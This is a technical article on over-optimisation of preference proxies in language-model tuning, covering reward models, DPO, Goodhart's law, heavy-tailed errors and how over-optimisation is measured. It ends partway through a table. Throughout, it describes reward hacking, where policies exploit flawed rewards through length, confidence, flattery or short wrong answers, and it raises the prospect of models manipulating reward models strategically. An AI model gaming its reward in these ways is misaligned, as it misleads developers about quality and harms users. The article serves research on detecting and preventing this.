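# Over-optimisation of preference proxies learned from ranked feedback

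## How ranked feedback becomes a training signal

Over-optimisation of a preference proxy is one way that tuning a language model can go wrong. Nobody has a formula for a good response, so developers collect rankings of a model's responses, fit a score to those rankings, and adjust the model to raise the score. The score only approximates what people want, so raising it usually improves the responses at first but makes them worse if the tuning goes on, even as the score keeps climbing. Researchers also call this reward hacking. The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although another model sometimes supplies the rankings and some methods use no reinforcement learning.

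A reader might be shown the prompt "Why does bread dough rise?" and three responses to it. Response A explains in two sentences that yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide and the stretchy dough traps the gas. Response B includes the same explanation within five paragraphs on the history of baking. Response C gives the wrong cause, water boiling in the dough. The reader ranks A first, B second and C last, usually written A ≻ B ≻ C. That ordering is a piece of ranked feedback with list size K = 3.

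The model being tuned is called the policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns each possible response y a probability π(y | x). The reference policy, π_ref, is the same model before preference tuning, usually after some supervised training on example responses. A real policy assigns probabilities to a vast number of responses, but to keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that A, B and C are the only possible ones and that the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

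### From a ranking to a probability

A ranking records what one person chose on one occasion, and people disagree. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, reports that its own researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way comparisons, against 25% for random guessing. The standard models therefore treat a ranking as a noisy measurement of hidden scores, where a response with a higher score r is more likely to be preferred but not certain to be.

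The Bradley–Terry model covers the case of two responses. The probability that A beats B is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. If the scores are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, then A beats B with probability 0.73 and beats C with probability 0.88. Only the gap counts: adding ten points to all three scores changes neither figure.

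The Plackett–Luce model extends this to a full ranking by treating it as a series of choices. The reader first picks a favourite from all three responses, with probability proportional to exp(r), and then picks again from those left:

P(A ≻ B ≻ C) = [exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C))] × [exp(r_B) / (exp(r_B) + exp(r_C))].

With the same scores this comes to about 0.49. The probability of ranking K responses in the order y_1 ≻ … ≻ y_K is the product, over positions k = 1 to K, of exp(r(y_k)) / (exp(r(y_k)) + … + exp(r(y_K))). The factor for last place always equals 1, because only one response remains. When K = 2, the product therefore reduces to exp(r(y_1)) / (exp(r(y_1)) + exp(r(y_2))), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

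Both models rest on an assumption about people that can fail. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, shows that Plackett–Luce coincides with a classic model from survival analysis, and that it suits only cases where the distribution of opinion about one response is consistently higher than the distribution for the other. Suppose half of all readers love response A's brevity and half find it curt, while everyone finds response B acceptable. The two distributions cross, and scores fitted to the rankings will probably misstate what readers want, even before any model is optimised against them.

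Developers often break a ranking into pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model. Labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the team trained its reward model on every resulting pair. Four responses give six pairs, and nine give 36. The bread ranking gives three: A over B, A over C, and B over C.

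### Fitting a reward model and then maximising it

The older route from rankings to a policy has two stages. First comes a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r_φ(x, y). For each pair in which response y_w won and y_l lost, training minimises

−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)),

the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded outcome. With A and C on equal scores this loss is 0.69. With a gap of two points in A's favour it drops to 0.13.

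The second stage tunes the policy to earn a high score without drifting far from its starting point. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it, the objective is to maximise

E[r_φ(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and the policy's own responses, and β > 0 sets the price of drift. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt,

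KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the policy than under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Practitioners often call it "KL distance", though it is not a true distance, since swapping the two distributions changes its value. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026. Rafailov and colleagues say a restraint is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of response in its training data, and because an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

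The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Substituting this definition turns the objective into −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions match, so the best choice is π = π*. The optimal policy, in other words, is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential bonus for its score.

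For the bread prompt, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10, at a KL divergence of 0.23 nats. Halving β gives 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02, at 0.72 nats. As β approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 1. Lowering β is one way to optimise harder. Others are training for longer and best-of-n, which means drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Developers can't compute Z(x) for a real language model because it is a sum over every possible text, so they approximate π* by reinforcement learning, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

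### Training on the rankings directly

Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut in the same solution. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward Z(x) is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt. In that gap it cancels. What remains gives the probability of a human choice in terms of policies and nothing else, so one can put the policy in training, π_θ, in place of π* and fit it to the rankings by maximum likelihood. The result is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), averaged over all pairs:

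L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ).

This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by the implicit reward, β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). The implicit reward is positive for a response that tuning has made more probable and negative for one it has made less probable. In the bread example at β = 1, the optimal policy's implicit rewards are 0.86 for A, −0.14 for B and −1.14 for C. These are the original scores of 2, 1 and 0, each reduced by log Z(x) = 1.14, so the gaps between them are unchanged.

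In theory, using an implicit reward loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, any reward function has an equivalent that can be written as an implicit reward and differs from the original only by a constant for each prompt. This constant also cancels in the Plackett–Luce model, which yields a listwise version of the loss.

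Each DPO step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The weight on each pair is proportional to σ applied to the loser's implicit reward minus the winner's, so the step is larger for pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly. At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are the same, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has the same weight. Methods that train on ranked feedback in this way, without a separate reward model, are called direct alignment methods. They remove the reward-modelling stage, but the implicit reward is still fitted to a limited sample of human choices.

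### Goodhart's law and the turning point

Optimising such a quantity has also caused trouble outside machine learning. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by monetary targets, and each tended to choose the measure of money with the steadiest past relation to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed as "Goodhart's Law" that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own account on a central-banking blog, he describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a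 good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of British universities.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave others a way to measure Goodhart's law in reward models. The proxy reward is the learned score or ordering that training optimises in place of true quality, and the gold reward is the measure that stands for true quality in an experiment. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the comparisons in place of people. They then fitted proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to its labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the proxies are deliberately smaller than the gold model to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are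 too complex for a finite network to capture. The gold reward is therefore true only by stipulation, and the experiment does not measure people's preferences directly.

Suppose the scores 2, 1 and 0 for the bread prompt are the gold reward, and the reward model has learned from other prompts that longer responses tend to win, so it gives B a 3 instead of a 1. As β falls, the exact solution changes as follows.

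| β | KL divergence (nats) | Probabilities of A, B, C | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no tuning | 0 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.17 | 0.28 | 0.14, 0.82, 0.04 | 2.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.05, 0.95, 0.00 | 2.94 | 1.05 |
| approaching 0 | 0.69 | 0, 1, 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

At first, B takes probability mostly from C, the wrong answer, and readers benefit. Once C has nearly vanished, almost the only way to raise the proxy reward further is to shift probability from A to B, which harms readers. Over-optimisation is this later stage, in which further optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers true quality. It begins at the amount of optimisation where true quality peaks, here 0.28 nats. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, mark the same point as the KL budget beyond which gold reward decreases.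 An over-optimised policy can still be better than an untuned one, as the last row shows (1.00 against 0.90), but it is worse than the policy that stopping earlier would have produced.

If the reward model had given A and B 2 points each and C none, mean gold reward would have climbed from 0.90 towards 1.29 and levelled off rather than declined, because a proxy that scores A and B equally never favours the worse of them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. Some errors do not even cause a plateau. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is too high by the same constant everywhere ranks responses exactly as the true reward does, so best-of-n selection under it produces no systematic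 decline. Usage in the literature is looser. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, count a metric as over-optimised once further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", which covers both plateaus and declines. Only the harmful case can be used to locate an onset, since a plateau has no peak.

Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting, though the two often occur together. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes them by whether the measurements being compared use the same metric. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same metric. An over-optimised policy can earn high proxy rewards on new prompts too, but the proxy reward is a flawed measure of quality. For example, a reward model that overvalues length will give high scores to long-winded responses whatever the topic,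 so testing the policy on unseen prompts with that same reward model will not reveal the problem.

Overfitting in the reward model can still create the error that the policy then exploits. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) analyses how a reward model overfits limited data and how, as the KL constraint loosens, the policy converges to one that may be much worse than the best available. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) goes further and treats overfitting as the form that over-optimisation takes in supervised learning. That view has some merit for direct alignment, where a single supervised loss both fits the rankings and updates the policy, making the two faults much harder to distinguish.

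## Why selecting on an imperfect proxy loses true quality

The reward model in the bread example overvalued length. Manheim and Garrabrant sort such failures into four kinds by mechanism. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise in it. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the proxy's old relationship to the goal breaks down. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, and adversarial Goodhart occurs when an agent with other goals exploits the proxy. The kinds often occur together. Some only make the improvement smaller than the proxy reward suggested, while others make the policy worse.

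### Noise that disappoints without causing decline

Suppose the proxy reward P is the gold reward X plus an independent error Z, and that X and Z are both normally distributed across the responses to a prompt. A response can then earn a high proxy reward because it is good or because its error happens to be large and positive, and the highest scorers usually have some of each.

The split between the two follows from a standard fact about normal variables. The expected value of X, given P, is a straight line in P whose slope is the covariance of X and P divided by the variance of P. Since Z is independent of X, the covariance is Var(X), and the variance of P is Var(X) + Var(Z). So

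E[X | P] − E[X] = (P − E[P]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Gao and colleagues prove that when errors are normal, the gain in gold reward is a fixed fraction of the gain in proxy reward. They also show that this holds approximately when errors are confined to a narrow range.

If X and Z have equal variances, the fraction is one half. With both variances equal to 1, the best of 10 responses has a proxy reward about 2.18 above average and a gold reward 1.09 above average. For the best of 100, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77, and for the best of 1,000, they are 4.58 and 2.29. The gap between the two rewards keeps growing, but so does the gold reward. The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise find only a very weak Goodhart effect when errors are normal.

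*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to beat because Bayes' rule gives the correction, which is to shrink each score towards the average. This makes the estimates of true quality more accurate. But if every response's score is equally noisy, they all shrink by the same fraction and the same response stays on top, so no better choice was available from that proxy.

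In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward did fall. They conclude that either the noise had a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed and the normal distribution is not. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is extreme, rather than both being fairly large. A response with an enormous proxy reward is then probably an ordinary response with an enormous error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top proxy values.

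Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy close to ordinary responses, can fail completely as a safeguard. Suppose the reference policy produces responses with proxy reward above t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy produces them with probability 10/t but otherwise behaves the same. Each of these responses has a reward above t, so the mean proxy reward rises by roughly 10 or more. The KL divergence is approximately (10/t) × log(10t²), which is 0.02 nats for t = 10,000 and 0.0003 nats for t = 1,000,000. The same gain therefore requires less divergence as the responses get more extreme. If the reference probability fell as exp(−t) instead, the change would require about 10 nats at either threshold.

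For any heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite mean, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high mean reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small divergence barely changes it, so the whole gain in proxy reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, where proxy reward is unlimited but true quality is no higher than under the reference policy.

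They also prove that if the error and true quality are both light-tailed and independent, true quality has no upper limit, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution, then lowering β towards zero raises expected true quality without bound. A similar divide appears when only responses above a proxy threshold are kept. If the error's tail is light enough, true quality rises indefinitely as the threshold goes up. If the tail is heavy enough, true quality eventually returns to the reference policy's average, so even independent noise can cause a decline by erasing earlier improvement.

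The catastrophic result shows only that bad policies exist, and not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would grow together. A bounded reward also rules the catastrophe out. A model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its rewards cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, but in practice it matters whether they look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

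Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with two open reward models, which had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that the larger model scored highly. The best one was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise mean reward by less than 0.03. They searched only a tiny part of the space, but found nothing like the extreme rewards at small divergence that the theorem needs.

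Light tails and independence together guarantee that true quality keeps rising. Real reward models seem to have light tails, yet Gao and colleagues saw it decline. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that independence fails, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

One of their examples shows that selection can fail even when only the variance of the error depends on true quality. True quality is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 for responses whose quality lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the proxy is unbiased. But only the mediocre responses have errors, and the very highest proxy rewards come almost entirely from them. Under extreme selection, expected true quality cannot exceed 1, even though much better responses exist and the proxy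 scores them perfectly.

### Features that stop tracking quality

A reward model's errors vary between responses because it was trained on some responses and not others. Length is the standard example. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better, so it scores longer answers higher at any length. They report that this was a real problem in other InstructGPT experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

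The fault is hard to see beforehand because testing the reward model on more responses of ordinary length would not reveal it. Suppose a response of L hundred words has quality L − L²/8, which peaks at 400 words and falls back to zero at 800. If the training responses run from 50 to 150 words, quality rises almost in a straight line over that range, and a straight-line proxy through the two ends is never wrong by more than about 0.03 there. But the proxy gives 3.1 at 400 words, where true quality is 2, and 6.1 at 800 words, where true quality is 0. A policy that maximises this proxy improves until its responses reach 400 words and gets steadily worse afterwards.

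Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, where one relationship holds everywhere but the observed range was too narrow to determine it. They distinguish it from a change in regime, where the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads low above the speed it was built for. *Embedded Agency* likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and considers the latter harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the decline in their experiments, and hence of the downward term in their fitted curves. Direct alignment is vulnerable to a related problem because its rankings cover only a few of the responses the policy can produce.

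The harmful response can simply be rare; it need not be outlandish. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible responses. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is their probability of being acceptable, which is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a spurious feature takes values of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The proxy reward is 0.6 times acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious feature, which comes to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst response has the highest proxy reward.

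The proxy looks good under the reference policy. Its correlation with acceptability is 0.88, because the two common responses make up 98% of the output and the proxy orders them correctly. The exact solution for the optimal policy gives the following results as β decreases.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Probability of the rare response | Mean proxy reward | Mean acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
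| no tuning | 0 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| approaching 0 | 3.91 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

As in the bread example, the decline begins once the response with the lowest proxy reward has almost disappeared, at about 0.6 nats in this case. Moving from the first response to the third then raises the proxy reward by 0.02 and lowers acceptability by 0.5. Unlike in the bread example, the fully optimised policy is much worse than the untuned one. Between the third row and the last, the mean proxy reward rises by only 0.021, while acceptability falls by more than half.

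### Correlation without causation, and exploitation

Length can fail as a proxy even within the range of the training data. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so that length and quality share a cause. A policy that learns to write longer answers without adding information gains proxy reward but no quality. This is causal Goodhart, and Gao and colleagues expect it to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, with gold reward lagging behind proxy reward. Causal Goodhart can be more harmful in other settings. Manheim and Garrabrant's examples include a teacher who drills students in test-taking, which weakens the link between scores on different tests, and a teacher who alters the grades.

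They tie the causal kind to intervening on a system rather than selecting among its existing states. For language models the distinction is less clear. Best-of-n clearly selects, and the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective only reweights responses that the reference policy could already produce. In practice, though, updating a network's shared parameters can make every answer longer at once, whether or not there is more to say, which is much closer to an intervention.

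Adversarial Goodhart needs a second agent. The usual example is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture this kind, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically. The researchers warned that their fitted curves might not hold for models that could.

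### How much a safe proxy would have to get right

In all these cases, the proxy is good in one place and bad in another. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises the question of whether an imperfect proxy can be safe everywhere. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if moving from some policy π in the set to another policy π′ in the set raises expected reward under one function and lowers it under the other. Otherwise, they are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may miss distinctions that matter, but raising it never reduces true reward.

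In their example, a robot can clean or skip each of three rooms: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

The safe case depends on the robot never acting at random. A robot that can act at random could clean only the attic, 60% of the time, or clean the attic half of the time and the kitchen always. The proxy for attic and bedroom gives the first plan 0.6 and the second 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5, so the worse plan scores higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they order every policy identically or if one of them is constant.

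Optimising an imperfect proxy can lower true reward because expected reward is linear in the probability a policy gives each response. With one prompt and three responses, every policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are the certain choice of A, B or C. Each reward function divides the triangle into parallel straight lines of equal expected reward. If the proxy's lines and the true reward's lines run in different directions, then from any point inside the triangle, some move raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Such moves are ruled out only if the two sets of lines are parallel and rise the same way, in which case the proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. The same holds among policies that score nearly as well as possible, because even a small region inside the triangle has room to move in every direction. For a finite list of policies, there is always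 a non-trivial unhackable proxy, meaning one that never rises while the true reward falls. This guarantee does not cover language model training, which adjusts probabilities continuously.

The definition is arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts every possible change of policy, however unlikely. The bread proxy with scores of 2, 2 and 0 is hackable under this definition, although optimising it led only to a plateau. Changing the reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0, 0.8 and 0.2 would raise the mean proxy score from 1.4 to 1.6 and lower mean gold reward from 0.9 to 0.8, but optimisation never makes that change.

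*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less demanding definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if fully optimising it gives a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy. Gans's example meets this definition because acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4. The original bread example does not, since its fully optimised policy is still better than the reference policy. Neither definition identifies where true reward peaks, which requires tracking true reward as optimisation proceeds.

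### Why the decline begins at a boundary

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe that path geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. All possible policies then fill a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree. At an angle of zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

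Steepest ascent on the proxy follows a straight line while it is inside the solid. If the angle between the proxy and true reward is below 90 degrees, true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, some probability has fallen to zero, so the path cannot continue in the same direction. It then follows the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower true reward.

The bread example shows the turn. Its solid is the triangle, and the angle between the proxy scores (2, 3, 0) and the gold scores (2, 1, 0) is about 49 degrees. From the reference policy, steepest ascent moves probability from C, mostly to B and a little to A, until A has 0.26, B has 0.74 and C has 0. Mean gold reward rises from 0.90 to 1.26. The path then follows the edge from A towards B, the only direction along it in which the proxy rises, and gold reward falls to 1.00. Gold reward peaks above the 1.10 of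 the KL-penalised path because the two methods move differently, but it declines for the same reason.

The account also explains why a decline becomes more likely as optimisation continues. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's own direction, and any of these turns may start to lower the true reward. This is less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is smaller. Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea on small artificial problems such as grid mazes and randomly generated environments, with proxies ranging from near copies of the true reward to unrelated ones. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That figure depends on the mix of problems and proxies tested, so it is not an estimate of how often the decline occurs in language models.

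If we know an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, we can stop optimising before any true reward within that limit could start to fall. The rule is to stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance travelled drops below a threshold set by the sine of that limit. In the experiments, this prevented every decline in true reward but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule guards against the worst candidate for the true reward, and most of the other candidates would still have been rising when it stopped.

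### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

When a reward model overvalues length, subtracting a length penalty can shift the problem elsewhere, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, using a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens from the reward and ran each setting with four random seeds.

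The penalty shortened the responses, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Tuning without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Features such as length, confidence and flattery correlate with one another, and each carries some information about quality. When one no longer raises the reward, optimisation increases another that does. Part of the effect may be more direct, because caveats make responses longer and the penalty therefore discourages them.

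The usual checks do not detect the substitution. A developer estimates how much the reward model depends on length from a fixed set of responses, removes that dependence, and confirms on similar responses that it is gone. Tuning then moves the policy to different responses, where length, confidence and quality relate differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can distinguish a real repair from a substitution, or from an overcorrection that lowers true quality without any substitution. This holds even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. They surveyed 30 published repair methods and found that none had been reported with the evidence needed to distinguish these cases. They recommend optimising against the repaired reward from at least two reference policies, then measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness.

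Adding a reward can harm quality just as subtracting a bias can, even when each reward is sound by itself. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for a response of fewer than 200 tokens. When asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, a small model trained for correctness alone reached the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. The same model trained on the sum of the two rewards used eight tokens and gave only the wrong answer, "1".

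True reward collapses because brevity is easier to achieve than correctness. A brief response always earns the reward for brevity, while an attempt at the problem only sometimes earns the reward for correctness, so brevity alone has the higher expected total reward when responses are seldom both brief and correct. In a simplified model of the training, Li and colleagues show true reward rising at first as real attempts replace useless responses, then falling as short guesses replace those attempts. Reducing the weight on brevity delayed the collapse without preventing it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed at another. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was also correct worked much better. With this rule, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22% when the two rewards were simply added.

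## How over-optimisation is detected and measured

Researchers detect over-optimisation by plotting true quality against the amount of optimisation. They measure both at several stages of tuning, or at several values of n in best-of-n sampling. Over-optimisation begins where true quality peaks. Most plots also show the proxy reward, which keeps rising after that point.

With reinforcement learning, the points on a curve of reward against KL divergence can come from successive checkpoints of one training run or from separate runs with different KL penalties. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used separate runs and trained each roughly to convergence, because a mid-run checkpoint may earn less reward than another policy at the same KL divergence. A curve of checkpoints can therefore understate the reward achievable at a given divergence.

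### Measuring true quality

In the gold-model method, the reference policy writes pairs of responses, and the gold model scores them. The higher-scoring response in each pair is marked as preferred in the proxy's training data. After tuning the policy against the proxy, researchers score the policy's new responses with the gold model. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 gold-labelled comparisons and held back a tenth to test the proxies. They also shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, because reward scores have no natural zero.

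The labels in that experiment were perfectly consistent, but human annotators often disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues therefore reused the design with a quarter of the labels flipped.

The gold model is also a neural network and may make the same mistakes as the proxy. If both overvalue length, the gold score can keep rising while human readers find the responses too long. Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models' scores correlate substantially with one another.

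Eisenstein and colleagues found that errors shared by the proxy and the evaluator hid a decline in quality. They trained their proxies on human comparisons and measured quality with two evaluators. One was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen them and was prompted to pick the better response. PaLM 2's judgements showed more over-optimisation, with win rates falling at high KL divergence.

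A judge model of this kind reports a win rate, the share of prompts on which it prefers the tuned policy's response to a baseline's. Judges have biases too, including one towards whichever response comes first, so evaluators usually ask twice, with the order reversed the second time. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) found that two versions of the Gemma 4 model chose the response in the same position both times on 15% and 17% of pairs, which means that their verdict depended on the order. The paper also averaged two gold models built on different model families. These agreed with each other on 91.4% of a set of test pairs, and the judges agreed with their average on about 86%.

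Win rates also ignore the size of a difference. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that opens with a refusal and then supplies the malicious instructions. It may beat a response that supplies them at once, but it is still unsafe. Win rates also saturate. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n can beat the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is already 80% at n = 4.

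Human ratings avoid the errors of models but are noisy. If several people rate each response, researchers can treat one person's ratings as the proxy and the average of the others as true quality. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) does this with existing collections of rated summaries, translations and stories. Averaging reduces the effect of one rater's errors, but not of errors that all the raters share.

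Gao and colleagues treat this gap between labels and human intent as a separate source of over-optimisation, which their experiments do not capture. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Even if every labeller honestly reported what they saw, a gold model that reproduced their labels perfectly would still reward the hand for only appearing to grasp the ball.

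### Measuring the amount of optimisation

Under reinforcement learning, researchers estimate the KL divergence by averaging the log ratio of tuned to reference probability over a sample of the policy's responses. This average is noisy and can be negative, which a true KL divergence cannot. Coste and colleagues instead average half the square of each log ratio. On the bread prompt with accurate scores and β = 1, their estimate is 0.24 nats and the true value is 0.23. The gap grows as the policy moves further from the reference. If every log ratio were 10, the KL divergence would be 10 nats, but their estimate would be 50. KL values from plots that use different estimators may therefore not be comparable.

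Best-of-n needs no sampling estimate, because its KL divergence has a standard formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Each response has a position u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference policy's output that it beats on proxy reward. A single draw from the reference policy is uniformly distributed over this range. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy is the average logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1) E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/n, this equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

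The derivation assumes that no two draws are the same response. Real policies do produce the same response more than once, and Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound. Many papers had used it as an exact value. With two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes.

The bread prompt has the same ceiling. The flawed proxy gives A, B and C scores of 2, 3 and 0, so best-of-n selects B more often as n grows, and the reference policy already writes B half the time.

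| n | log n − (n − 1)/n (nats) | True KL on the bread prompt (nats) | Mean gold reward on the bread prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 1.07 |
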